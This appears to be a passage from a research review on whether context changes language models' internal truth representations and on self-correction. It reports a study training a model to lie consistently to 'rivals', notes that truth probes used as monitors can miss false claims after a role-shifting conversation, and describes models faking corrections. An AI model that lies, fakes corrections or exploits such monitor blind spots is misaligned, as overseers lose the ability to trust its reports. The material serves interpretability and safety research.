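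Stories had much less effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, the margin for questions on that topic barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The topic's vocabulary alone therefore doesn't cause the flip. These results don't show whether the model is playing a role or has changed its view, since people don't normally change their view of the sun after reading a novel either.

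The best evidence against a lasting change of view comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's margin moved back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. A model that had been persuaded wouldn't change its view with every message. The pattern would appear if the model were playing a role, or if the probe tracked whatever answer the current speaker would give.

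The researchers also added a final turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user said it had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back, but not far enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, even though the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. So the size of the margin isn't a reliable guide to how well the model will answer.

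### What the refitted probe could be measuring

Adding opposite-day prompts makes it unlikely that the probe simply tracks the answer a prompt asks for, but the probe could still be measuring what the speaker believes. Somebody playing opposite day knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun and says otherwise because of the game. The speaker's beliefs therefore match the truth in all the training prompts, so training on them can't separate the two. They differ only when the speaker is a character who believes in chakras.

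In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this kind of overlap perfect aliasing and shows how badly it can mislead. The study's prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher fits a probe only to conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are the same in every example, but in conversations with rivals they are always opposites.

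Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals, then tested whether probes could read the true bit from its activations. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe fitted to both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the rival cases, so the activations still contained the true bit, at least as a copy of what the prompt had stated. A probe fitted only to allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, ranking almost every pair backwards. That score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had replaced the truth with the lie.

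This second probe, which resembles the one that Lampinen and colleagues refitted, didn't always keep working in a new setting. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the direction from the original game scored 0.282, while a new probe scored 1.000. A direction can therefore keep working through one kind of reversal but flip in another context, even though a new probe can still decode the truth there.

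The next step would be to fit a new probe within the chakra conversation. If a probe trained on some of the topic questions could pick out the true answers to others, the conversation would not have erased the information, and the model would still have it along a different direction. The probe would not show whether the model used that information. Steering along Jayabahu's second direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tried on the Gemma model that always lied.

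*Not One Belief* (2026) also gives some reason to suspect that such probes follow the model's answers. It reports that when a probe was fitted to the first turn of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B and then left unchanged, its output moved with the answer the model kept.

### From a fact to the answer the prompt calls for

The layers where a flip appears may help show how it happens. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie, and found the direction from false to true statements separately for each instruction. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. They began to diverge in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The researchers conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction.

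The same thing happened in a task unrelated to lying. When the model had to give an object's position from another person's viewpoint, the direction for left and right flipped in the later layers. So a late flip may just be the model converting information it already represents into the answer the prompt requires.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the honest run with those heads' average outputs from the lying runs. This pushed the answers towards lies and made the direction turn. As they point out, this shows that the lying and the turning have a common cause, but not that one produces the other.

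In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the flip was present in Gemma as soon as the probe could identify true answers, with no earlier stage at which the topic questions still had their original order. That is a little more like a model starting from a different premise than one retrieving a fact and inverting it. But the two studies used different models, prompts and methods for finding directions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

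### Is playing a role enough?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role is enough to flip the direction. They asked models to play fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They then compared false statements that a character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

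With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. The truth probe gave the character's false beliefs somewhat higher scores than the other false statements, but it didn't place them among the true ones. Giving the model biographical questions and answers in the character's voice had a similar, smaller effect.

Some changes to the weights had larger effects than others. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, training the model on a character's conversations raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. In the misaligned model, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. When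 a user challenged false statements, this model defended them 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the model trained on characters.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the role-playing reading. The Darwin prompt and the story request both state plainly that the model is playing somebody, which may let it represent both what is true and what the character would think. The chakra conversation may give fewer signs that the speaker's claims are a performance. To test this, researchers could replay the chakra script with and without an opening line from the user asking the model to play a guru. If that line prevented the flip, how the prompt frames the role would matter more than the role itself.

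Whether the model's belief changed also depends on what "belief" means. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a conversation about chakras cannot change the model's default belief, because the definition concerns what the model says in another context. If belief instead means whatever guides the model's answers in the present conversation, the model did come to believe in chakras. Choosing between these definitions is the same as choosing between the fixed function $f$ and the function $f(C, \cdot)$ obtained by fixing the context $C$, and probing the model cannot settle that choice.

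### Context and steering as changes in the odds

The formula that Bigelow and colleagues used for the effect of $N$ flipped examples offers a way to describe such a flip without deciding whether it is a role or a belief. The competing hypotheses can also be about the speaker, for example that the speaker has a certain personality. Steering adds one more term:

$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

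Here $m$ is the steering strength and $a$ is its effect per unit. The term follows from assuming that the log odds of a hypothesis are a linear function of the activations. Adding $m$ times a fixed direction then adds the same amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. In this model, steering changes the starting preference and examples supply evidence.

Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the two hypotheses become equally likely after 16 examples, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$ cancels $b$. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this crossover point to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. A small amount of steering can therefore greatly change when a language model's behaviour changes. The fitted model was tested on five personality traits, including psychopathy and narcissism. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's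 behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and its predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the measured ones.

On this account, the chakra conversation is evidence that the speaker is a spiritual teacher, and the answers flip once the speaker is more likely to be a spiritual teacher than the ordinary assistant. Answers about general facts stay the same because both speakers would give the same ones.

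However, a good fit doesn't show that the model contains such hypotheses. Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted the formula to their walks on a grid and a ring by setting each graph's starting log odds to $b_0 - \lambda C$, where $C$ is the number of bits needed to list the graph's connections (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring). They took the positive $\lambda$ they found as a sign that the model penalises complicated structures, which copying wouldn't do. But with only two graphs, $\lambda$ is positive whenever the grid has the lower starting value, whatever the reason. Testing the idea would take many graphs of different complexity.

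A steering experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At the token just before the answer, they found a direction that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation, steering along it made the model answer "Yes" to the chakra questions more often. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it answer "No" more often. In the formula, context can change how much steering the model needs but can't reverse the steering's effect.

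This reversal is some of the better evidence for the revision view, because it concerns what later layers do with a direction and not just what a probe can decode. But the effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, and it involved a different direction, at a different token, from the factuality direction that flipped. Lampinen and colleagues say they haven't tested whether that factuality direction affects behaviour. Training could also have produced a mechanism that reads the same direction differently depending on who is speaking.

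### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Whichever reading is right, the flip is a problem for monitoring a model through its activations. Suppose a company fits a factuality probe to short questions and uses it to stop conversations in which the model represents its own statements as false. In the chakra conversation, the probe would miss false claims and might flag true ones. Fitting the probe without labels doesn't solve this. Lampinen and colleagues tried a method that searches for a direction on which "Yes" and "No" get consistent, opposite scores. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

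Smaller changes of context also move truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that for factual questions, probes fitted with and without an instruction to judge correctness were almost at right angles in some layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth directions with and without a supporting text in four models. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in middle layers, and in three of the models the angle between them grew again in later layers. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than texts that agreed with it.

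Two quite different directions can separate the same true and false statements equally well, so the angle between them alone doesn't establish a change of meaning. Testing a probe from one context in the other is more informative. The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* sometimes became much less accurate when the prompt changed.

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into thousands of features, depend even more on stable meanings. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, then apply the label wherever the feature appears. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that the standard training method also treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens. But they found that the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. 500 random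 vectors would account for only about 12 percent in a stream of 4,096 numbers.

Their alternative splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

In conversations, the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's, while ordinary sparse autoencoders mixed them together. The predictable part also recovered the map from a random walk much better than the autoencoders did. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the predictions as the map would require for four of the nine words. A method that separates slowly changing context from new information might help detect a change of role before it affects a factuality probe.

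It wouldn't remove the basic problem, though. Lubana and colleagues no longer assume that features at different times are independent, but they still build both parts from a single dictionary of directions that stays the same throughout the text. They therefore still assume that each direction has a fixed meaning.

Perhaps the meaning lies in the relations between representations rather than in any one direction. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared activations for about a thousand words in a neutral phrase with those in other phrases, such as ones about the feelings a word evokes. Each word's activations shifted differently, and the most common direction of movement explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variance, so no single vector could describe a phrase's effect.

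However, the pattern of movements was similar across models. One can predict how the phrase would move "justice" in Llama by finding the words that move most like "justice" in Qwen and averaging how those words move in Llama. These predictions were much better than chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because the relations among their context-dependent representations stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently.

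They measured agreement between models given the same phrases, not stability within one model over a conversation. In the chakra conversation, some relations clearly changed. At the start, right answers about chakras and right answers about physics were on the same side of the factuality direction, relative to the wrong ones. At the end, they were on opposite sides. A rotation of the whole space would have preserved these relations.

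The agreement between models suggests that they learn in training how context should move a concept, as the fixed-base view predicts. If this also holds in longer conversations, replaying one script to several capable models should flip the same questions in each, at about the same turn.

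## Whether written self-correction changes the answer or repeats it

Replaying a script about chakras changed Gemma's answers from the outside, but reasoning models also change their own answers by writing something like "wait, that's wrong", which then becomes part of their input. On the revision view, such a sentence could change how the model uses a concept from then on, while on the fixed-base view it only gives the model another attempt with the same abilities, which may well repeat the mistake.

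Models correct themselves in three kinds of situation: after outside feedback, such as an error message from a program they wrote; after a user asks them to check an answer without telling them anything new; and in the middle of their reasoning, without any request. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* describes the hypothesis behind much of the work on self-correction, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Outside feedback is the least useful for testing this hypothesis because it adds information the model didn't have.

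### Asking a model to check its work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the best results in enthusiastic early reports of self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers. The experimenters had used those answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so it never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

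That help matters a great deal on multiple-choice questions. With it, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question. But the model had up to two more tries at each question it had missed. Picking at random among the untried options would get half of those questions right and raise the score to 87.9 percent.

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again, without access to the correct answers. Revision made the models less accurate. On 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

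"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tests whether criticism improves answers more than extra attempts do. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other and produced nine answers per question, they solved 83.0 percent of the GSM8K math problems. A majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2 percent.

Whether a second look pays off depends heavily on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and measured two rates separately. The recovery rate $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. If the initial accuracy is $a$, accuracy changes by

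$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,R - a\,H$$

Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 17.4 percent of GSM8K problems correctly. Revision fixed 35.0 percent of its wrong answers and made 19.1 percent of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. At these rates, any model that started above 65 percent would have lost accuracy. Revision lowered the scores of 10 of 28 models on GSM8K, 20 of 28 on yes/no questions about a text, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

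The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang tried five instructions on the yes/no questions, using the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forcefully an instruction urged a change, the more the harm exceeded the benefit. This suggests that the models partly took the request as a hint that they had been wrong.

Reasoning models have had the same problem. Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, compared ways of revising an answer on five tasks, including competition mathematics and the Game of 24, in which one combines four numbers to make 24. Their own method has the model restate the problem's variables and constraints in general terms before solving it again. These are the average scores after one revision:

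| Model | First answer | Criticise and revise | Checklist of questions | Restate the task and solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 32% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 49% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 45% | 72% |

With the checklist, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87 percent to zero. That looks more like answers in the wrong format than the model rejecting every correct solution, so some of the damage may not be due to bad reasoning. Still, for both reasoning models, criticising an answer worked less well than restating the task. Going back to the problem and solving it again did help, and this doesn't require the model to find its mistake.

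### The "aha moment"

Correction in mid-reasoning became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format and showing it no worked examples. Partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of a problem to reconsider it and wrote, "That's an aha moment I can flag here." *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces the passage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the R1 models often write "wait" or "alternatively" when they begin to reconsider.

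DeepSeek presented the passage as an example of the sophisticated behaviour that reinforcement learning can unexpectedly produce, but one passage can't show how often such moments happen or whether they help. To find out, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models (1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters) with DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They saved each model at regular intervals during training and had every saved version answer each problem eight times at each randomness setting. GPT-4o then marked the answers in which the model abandoned one strategy for another.

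Such shifts occurred in 6.31 percent of more than a million reasoning traces. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's formal definition of an "aha" is stricter. For a given problem, checkpoint $k$ counts only if every earlier checkpoint $i$ usually failed and seldom shifted,

$$P_i(\text{right}) < \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2 \quad\text{for all } i < k,$$

and if answers with a shift do better at checkpoint $k$ than answers in general:

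$$P_k(\text{right} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{right}) > \delta_3$$

The detector for these events flagged only 1.79 percent of samples, and some of those may have been due to chance. The required gain $\delta_3$ was just above zero, so the last condition held if one of the eight answers had a shift and was the only correct one.

The definition also makes an "aha" an event in training, where the weights change from one checkpoint to the next. A model may therefore suddenly solve a problem because of its new weights and not because of anything in its context. The definition works for testing DeepSeek's claim about training, but it can't distinguish the fixed-base view from the revision view.

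Overall, the smallest model was right in 2.57 percent of the traces with shifts and 16.44 percent of those without. This comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics, it was right in 14.4 percent of traces with shifts and 32.7 percent of those without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, this gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so much of the gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on hard problems. On crosswords, answers with shifts were right more often (20.1 against 9.6 percent), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the same-problem comparison.

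d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call the shifts generally harmful. The remaining gap on mathematics doesn't establish that, because a model may change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. People who call a plumber have more leaks than people who don't. To measure the effect of a shift, one would have to stop the model just before it and make it carry on with its first strategy.

A check on the full DeepSeek-R1 also found few shifts, and lower accuracy when they occurred. But R1 was right in only 54 percent of the mathematics traces without a shift. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured its accuracy at 91.9 percent on the same 500 problems, a test called MATH-500. Something in the later check's set-up probably lowered R1's accuracy, so the check is weak evidence of how R1 normally corrects itself.

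### Making a model reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also forced the models to reconsider. They took a first answer, then ran the model again with an added sentence telling it to wait, reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 8.41 points across all 320,000 pairs of answers. The gain was larger in the fifth of cases where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. Crosswords improved by only 0.45 points and Rush Hour by 0.01.

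Zhang's formula makes this result compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Huang and colleagues. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers, about 23 percent of them, but also changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, again about 23 percent. The model gained because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80 percent accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points.

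Chance alone doesn't explain the gain, since another attempt under the same conditions would be no better on average than the first. But the gain may not have come from reconsidering the answer, because the added sentence included an instruction to think step by step. In the study by Skianis and Likas, a similar phrase alone raised a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics by 18 points. A better control would add the step-by-step instruction without suggesting that something was wrong.

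### Reflection that brings back the same mistake

A model that has understood its mistake should at least avoid repeating it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this with eight leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to supply four trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying existing test items. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five.

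Three of the eight models marked all the questions. The model that wrote each rejected question then explained what was wrong with it, wrote advice for itself, and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. However, 85 percent of the new attempts that failed did so in the same way as before.

That figure covers only the failed attempts, and some kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would produce a match about 75 percent of the time. The observed rate is about 11 points higher than that. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrote that it wasn't on the test, although it was. After reflecting, it gave the same justification and chose the same riddle again.

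The rise in scores is also less impressive than it looks, because accepted questions stayed accepted and a model's score could not fall. When the models had to invent questions, they started at 17 percent and reached 28. If replacements had succeeded as often as first attempts, the models would have reached about 31 percent. When they had to find and adapt existing riddles, the same calculation gives 49 percent, and they reached 60. So reflection seems to have helped when a model could search for a different riddle, but not when it had to invent one. Simply asking for a replacement also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection.

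### Planting an error in the model's reasoning

Natural mistakes are hard to study, since a model may fail to correct one simply because it can't solve the problem. Silver and colleagues therefore inserted mistakes into reasoning about problems that models could usually solve. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued as if it had written everything itself.

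One problem stated that a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her hourly pay of \$10, but the altered solution used 1.5 and got \$15. Llama 3.3 70B continued by pointing out that the problem gave a factor of 1.2, and corrected the rate to \$12. On GSM8K, the models' accuracy was:

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own solution | Error in another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
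| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 recovered almost completely, and two ordinary models recovered more than 40 percent of the time without special training for it. The ability therefore existed before reinforcement learning strengthened it. QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered much less often when it had to continue a solution it had not written. Silver and colleagues suggest that training tied QwQ's ability to correct errors to its own style of writing. This fits a learned procedure that familiar text triggers better than it fits a general understanding of having made a mistake.

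Models can also fail to use a correction ability they clearly have. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which success falls when the error is the model's own:

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

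A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent, close to the average of 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent.

Part of the effect probably comes from where the error appears in the conversation. In Tsui's simplest example, the model's reply to 1 + 1 already contains "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there. If the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, which gives it a chance to do the sum. Adding "Wait" also makes it keep writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of its position.

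Either way, the models already had the knowledge they needed to correct themselves, and one word was enough to make them use it. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

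Reasoning models also seem to have learned to doubt steps before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this proactive correction, to distinguish it from correction prompted by a contradiction or a failed check. It appeared consistently in four reasoning models and was largely absent in ordinary models. But the study counted only traces that went from a wrong path to a right answer, so we can't tell from its counts how often such doubt is useful.

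### Three ways to continue from one wrong step

A right answer after a planted error doesn't mean that the model noticed the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three outcomes and illustrate them with a problem about apples. A girl has five apples and buys three more. The model's correct solution contains the step "5 + 3 = 8". The researchers replace it with a step in which she buys seven, so that the total is 12, and delete everything after it. The model then continues in one of these ways:

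- In a silent bypass, it writes that she has 8 apples in total and carries on.
- In a self-correction, it writes that the problem gives 3 and not 7, and works out 5 + 3 = 8.
- In error propagation, it writes that she now has 12 apples.

In the first case, the number 8 no longer appears anywhere in the text, so the model has to recompute it from the 5 and the 3 in the problem without writing the step out. In the second case, it recomputes the 8 in writing. The activations at the false "7" and "12" are identical in all three cases, because later text can't change them. The outcomes differ in which earlier numbers the model uses.

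Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B on 21,238 continuations, using only questions that it had first answered correctly. Overall, 45.3 percent were silent bypasses, 26.9 percent self-corrections and 27.8 percent error propagation. The mix varied greatly by task:

| Task | Accuracy without planted errors | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
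| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The figure for self-correction is too high. Another language model judged the continuations, and its instructions counted a model as correcting itself if it silently used the right number. Two people who checked 500 continuations mostly called such cases bypasses. Among continuations where the error did not spread, the judge labelled between 4 and 89 percent as bypasses, depending on its instructions. The people and the judge agreed much more often on whether the error had spread, giving the same label in 96 percent of cases.

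The planted errors also differed between tasks. In school mathematics they were wrong numbers or operations, and elsewhere they were mostly false claims, such as confidently asserting the wrong option. Jia and Mu therefore planted wrong numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, and the error spread in 64.5 percent of cases, about 16 times as often as in school mathematics.

This pattern makes sense if models recover by recomputing. Gemma can add 5 and 3 within one pass through its layers, so it doesn't need the written total. It can't do a long calculation that way, so it has to rely on intermediate results in the text, and if one of those is wrong, the later ones will be too. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1 let far fewer errors spread than Gemma did on the exam questions (2.7 percent) and the hard puzzles (16.8 percent), but slightly more in school mathematics (5.1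 percent).

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Some models carry a planted error through their written reasoning to a wrong conclusion, then give the right final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 55 to 78 percent of GSM8K problems for three models distilled from R1. These models explicitly corrected the error in less than 6 percent of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7 percent.

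Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect errors internally without writing about them. The models also recovered from errors on new problems of the same kind, which suggests they hadn't memorised the answers. They recovered even when the question was hidden, which suggests they weren't ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again from the question.

The second control does not rule out recomputation. Even with the question hidden, a planted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model can recompute the sum from the reasoning itself. It could do so without detecting that the 6 was wrong.

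Recomputing would also explain why the models so rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When no error was planted, the final answer corrected wrong reasoning in at most 1.9 percent of all problems. Most of the reasoning was right to begin with, but even when it was wrong, the models recovered at most about one time in nine. Solving the problem again works for planted errors because they are usually in problems the model can solve, but when a model makes its own error, it usually can't solve the problem and a fresh attempt is likely to fail too. Similarly, Tsui found that ordinary models caught only 4 to 11 percent of their own uncorrected mistakes when these were presented as a user's.

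None of these experiments can show that a correction changed a representation, because working out the answer again would produce the same result. A better test would check whether a correction affects later problems. Suppose a model has read that a florp is a boat sunk for insurance money, but at first treats it like any other boat, then notices the mistake. If the model has revised its representation of a florp, it should stop making the mistake in later questions about crews, harbours or bank loans, without having to correct itself each time.

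Some evidence suggests that a model's corrections often leave its original mistake in place, even within a single problem. *FoE* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted a message into a reasoning model's context saying that it had made an error. Sometimes the model found and fixed the error, and sometimes it refused to. In other cases, which the study calls fake correction, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the original mistake. Real correction was more common in the model's first solution to a problem, while refusals and fake corrections dominated in later alternative solutions.

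### Corrections by current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Planting an error requires writing words into the model's own reply. Silver et al. and Tsui both note that many commercial models don't allow this.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), a study of six frontier models, examined how models explain their mistakes afterwards. It found that a model's account of an error could differ from its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. The sessions shared no context and the weights did not change between them, so an explanation in one could hardly have improved the next. The study also describes Li's (2026) finding that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do. The stronger models' errors are deeper, which fits the idea that a model corrects the mistakes it could have avoided on another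 try.

The mathematical results of 2026 are indirect evidence that the best models correct themselves well. If a solution takes 5,000 steps and a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed without correction. By Aaronson's account, OpenAI's model solved about a tenth of its open problems in a single attempt, so it probably caught many of its own mistakes. However, it spent three hours on each solution, which also gave it time to work out every doubtful step again.

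## What happens inside a model when it reverses itself

The text alone can't show whether a model detected its mistake or just redid the calculation, so researchers have examined the activations just before a model writes "wait" and compared them with those of the same model before reasoning training. If the fixed-base view is right, a reversal should use features the model already had before that training.

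### A direction older than the behaviour

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model Llama-3.1-8B on text written by a stronger model, R1. The distilled model often backtracks, but the base model doesn't.

The distilled model worked through 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then looked for a direction by taking a difference in means:

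$$v = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

Here $h(p)$ is the residual stream at position $p$ in one layer, $M^+$ is a set of positions shortly before backtracking, and $M^-$ is a comparison set of positions from across the traces. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one problem, such as an ant walking along the edges of a cube, and keeps what the positions in $M^+$ share. The vector worked best when taken from layer 10 of 32 and from positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually the start of the previous sentence.

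They also had the base model read the same traces and computed a second vector from its activations. Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made "wait" and "hmm" more frequent, by about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.02.

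Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation gave an existing representation a new use. The direction's presence in the base model is not very surprising, because that model learned to predict text, and whatever marks the sentence before a "wait" helps to predict what follows. The distilled model also started from the base model's weights. More interestingly, pushing activations along the same direction had different effects in the two models, which suggests that distillation changed what later layers do with it. The vector doesn't work by directly raising the score of "wait". When the researchers applied the output matrix to the base model's layer-10 vector, the result didn't favour backtracking words.

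These findings have several limitations. A base model may rarely write text in which "wait" would fit, whatever its activations contain. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did. The direction is active through much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Keyword counts are also a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences with the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent under strong steering. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83 percent.

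### What would count as a new feature

The base model could have lacked the feature in two ways. Its activations might not have contained the direction at all, in which case a probe would fail on the base model and succeed on the distilled one with the same text. Or the direction might have been there, but no later layer responded to it appropriately. Ward and colleagues' result rules out the first possibility for this direction but not the second.

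The researchers suspect that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. If it means "this step is doubtful", for example, and the base model uses it to choose words like "probably", then distillation would have changed only how the model responds to an existing feature. If the base model did nothing with the direction, it would be fairer to say that distillation turned a by-product into a feature.

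In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched the same pair of models for features that only one of them has. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with a single set of features. Each feature has one vector per model, and it counts as belonging to the distilled model alone if the base model's vector is close to zero. They picked the 50 features out of 32,768 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

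Both groups contained many shared features and some that belonged only to the distilled model, which were more common among the features that suppress "wait". So distillation seems to have added features, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that crosscoders sort features imperfectly. Some features affected more than the word itself. Steering along one made the model return to its initial approach, and steering along another made it repeat that it didn't know.

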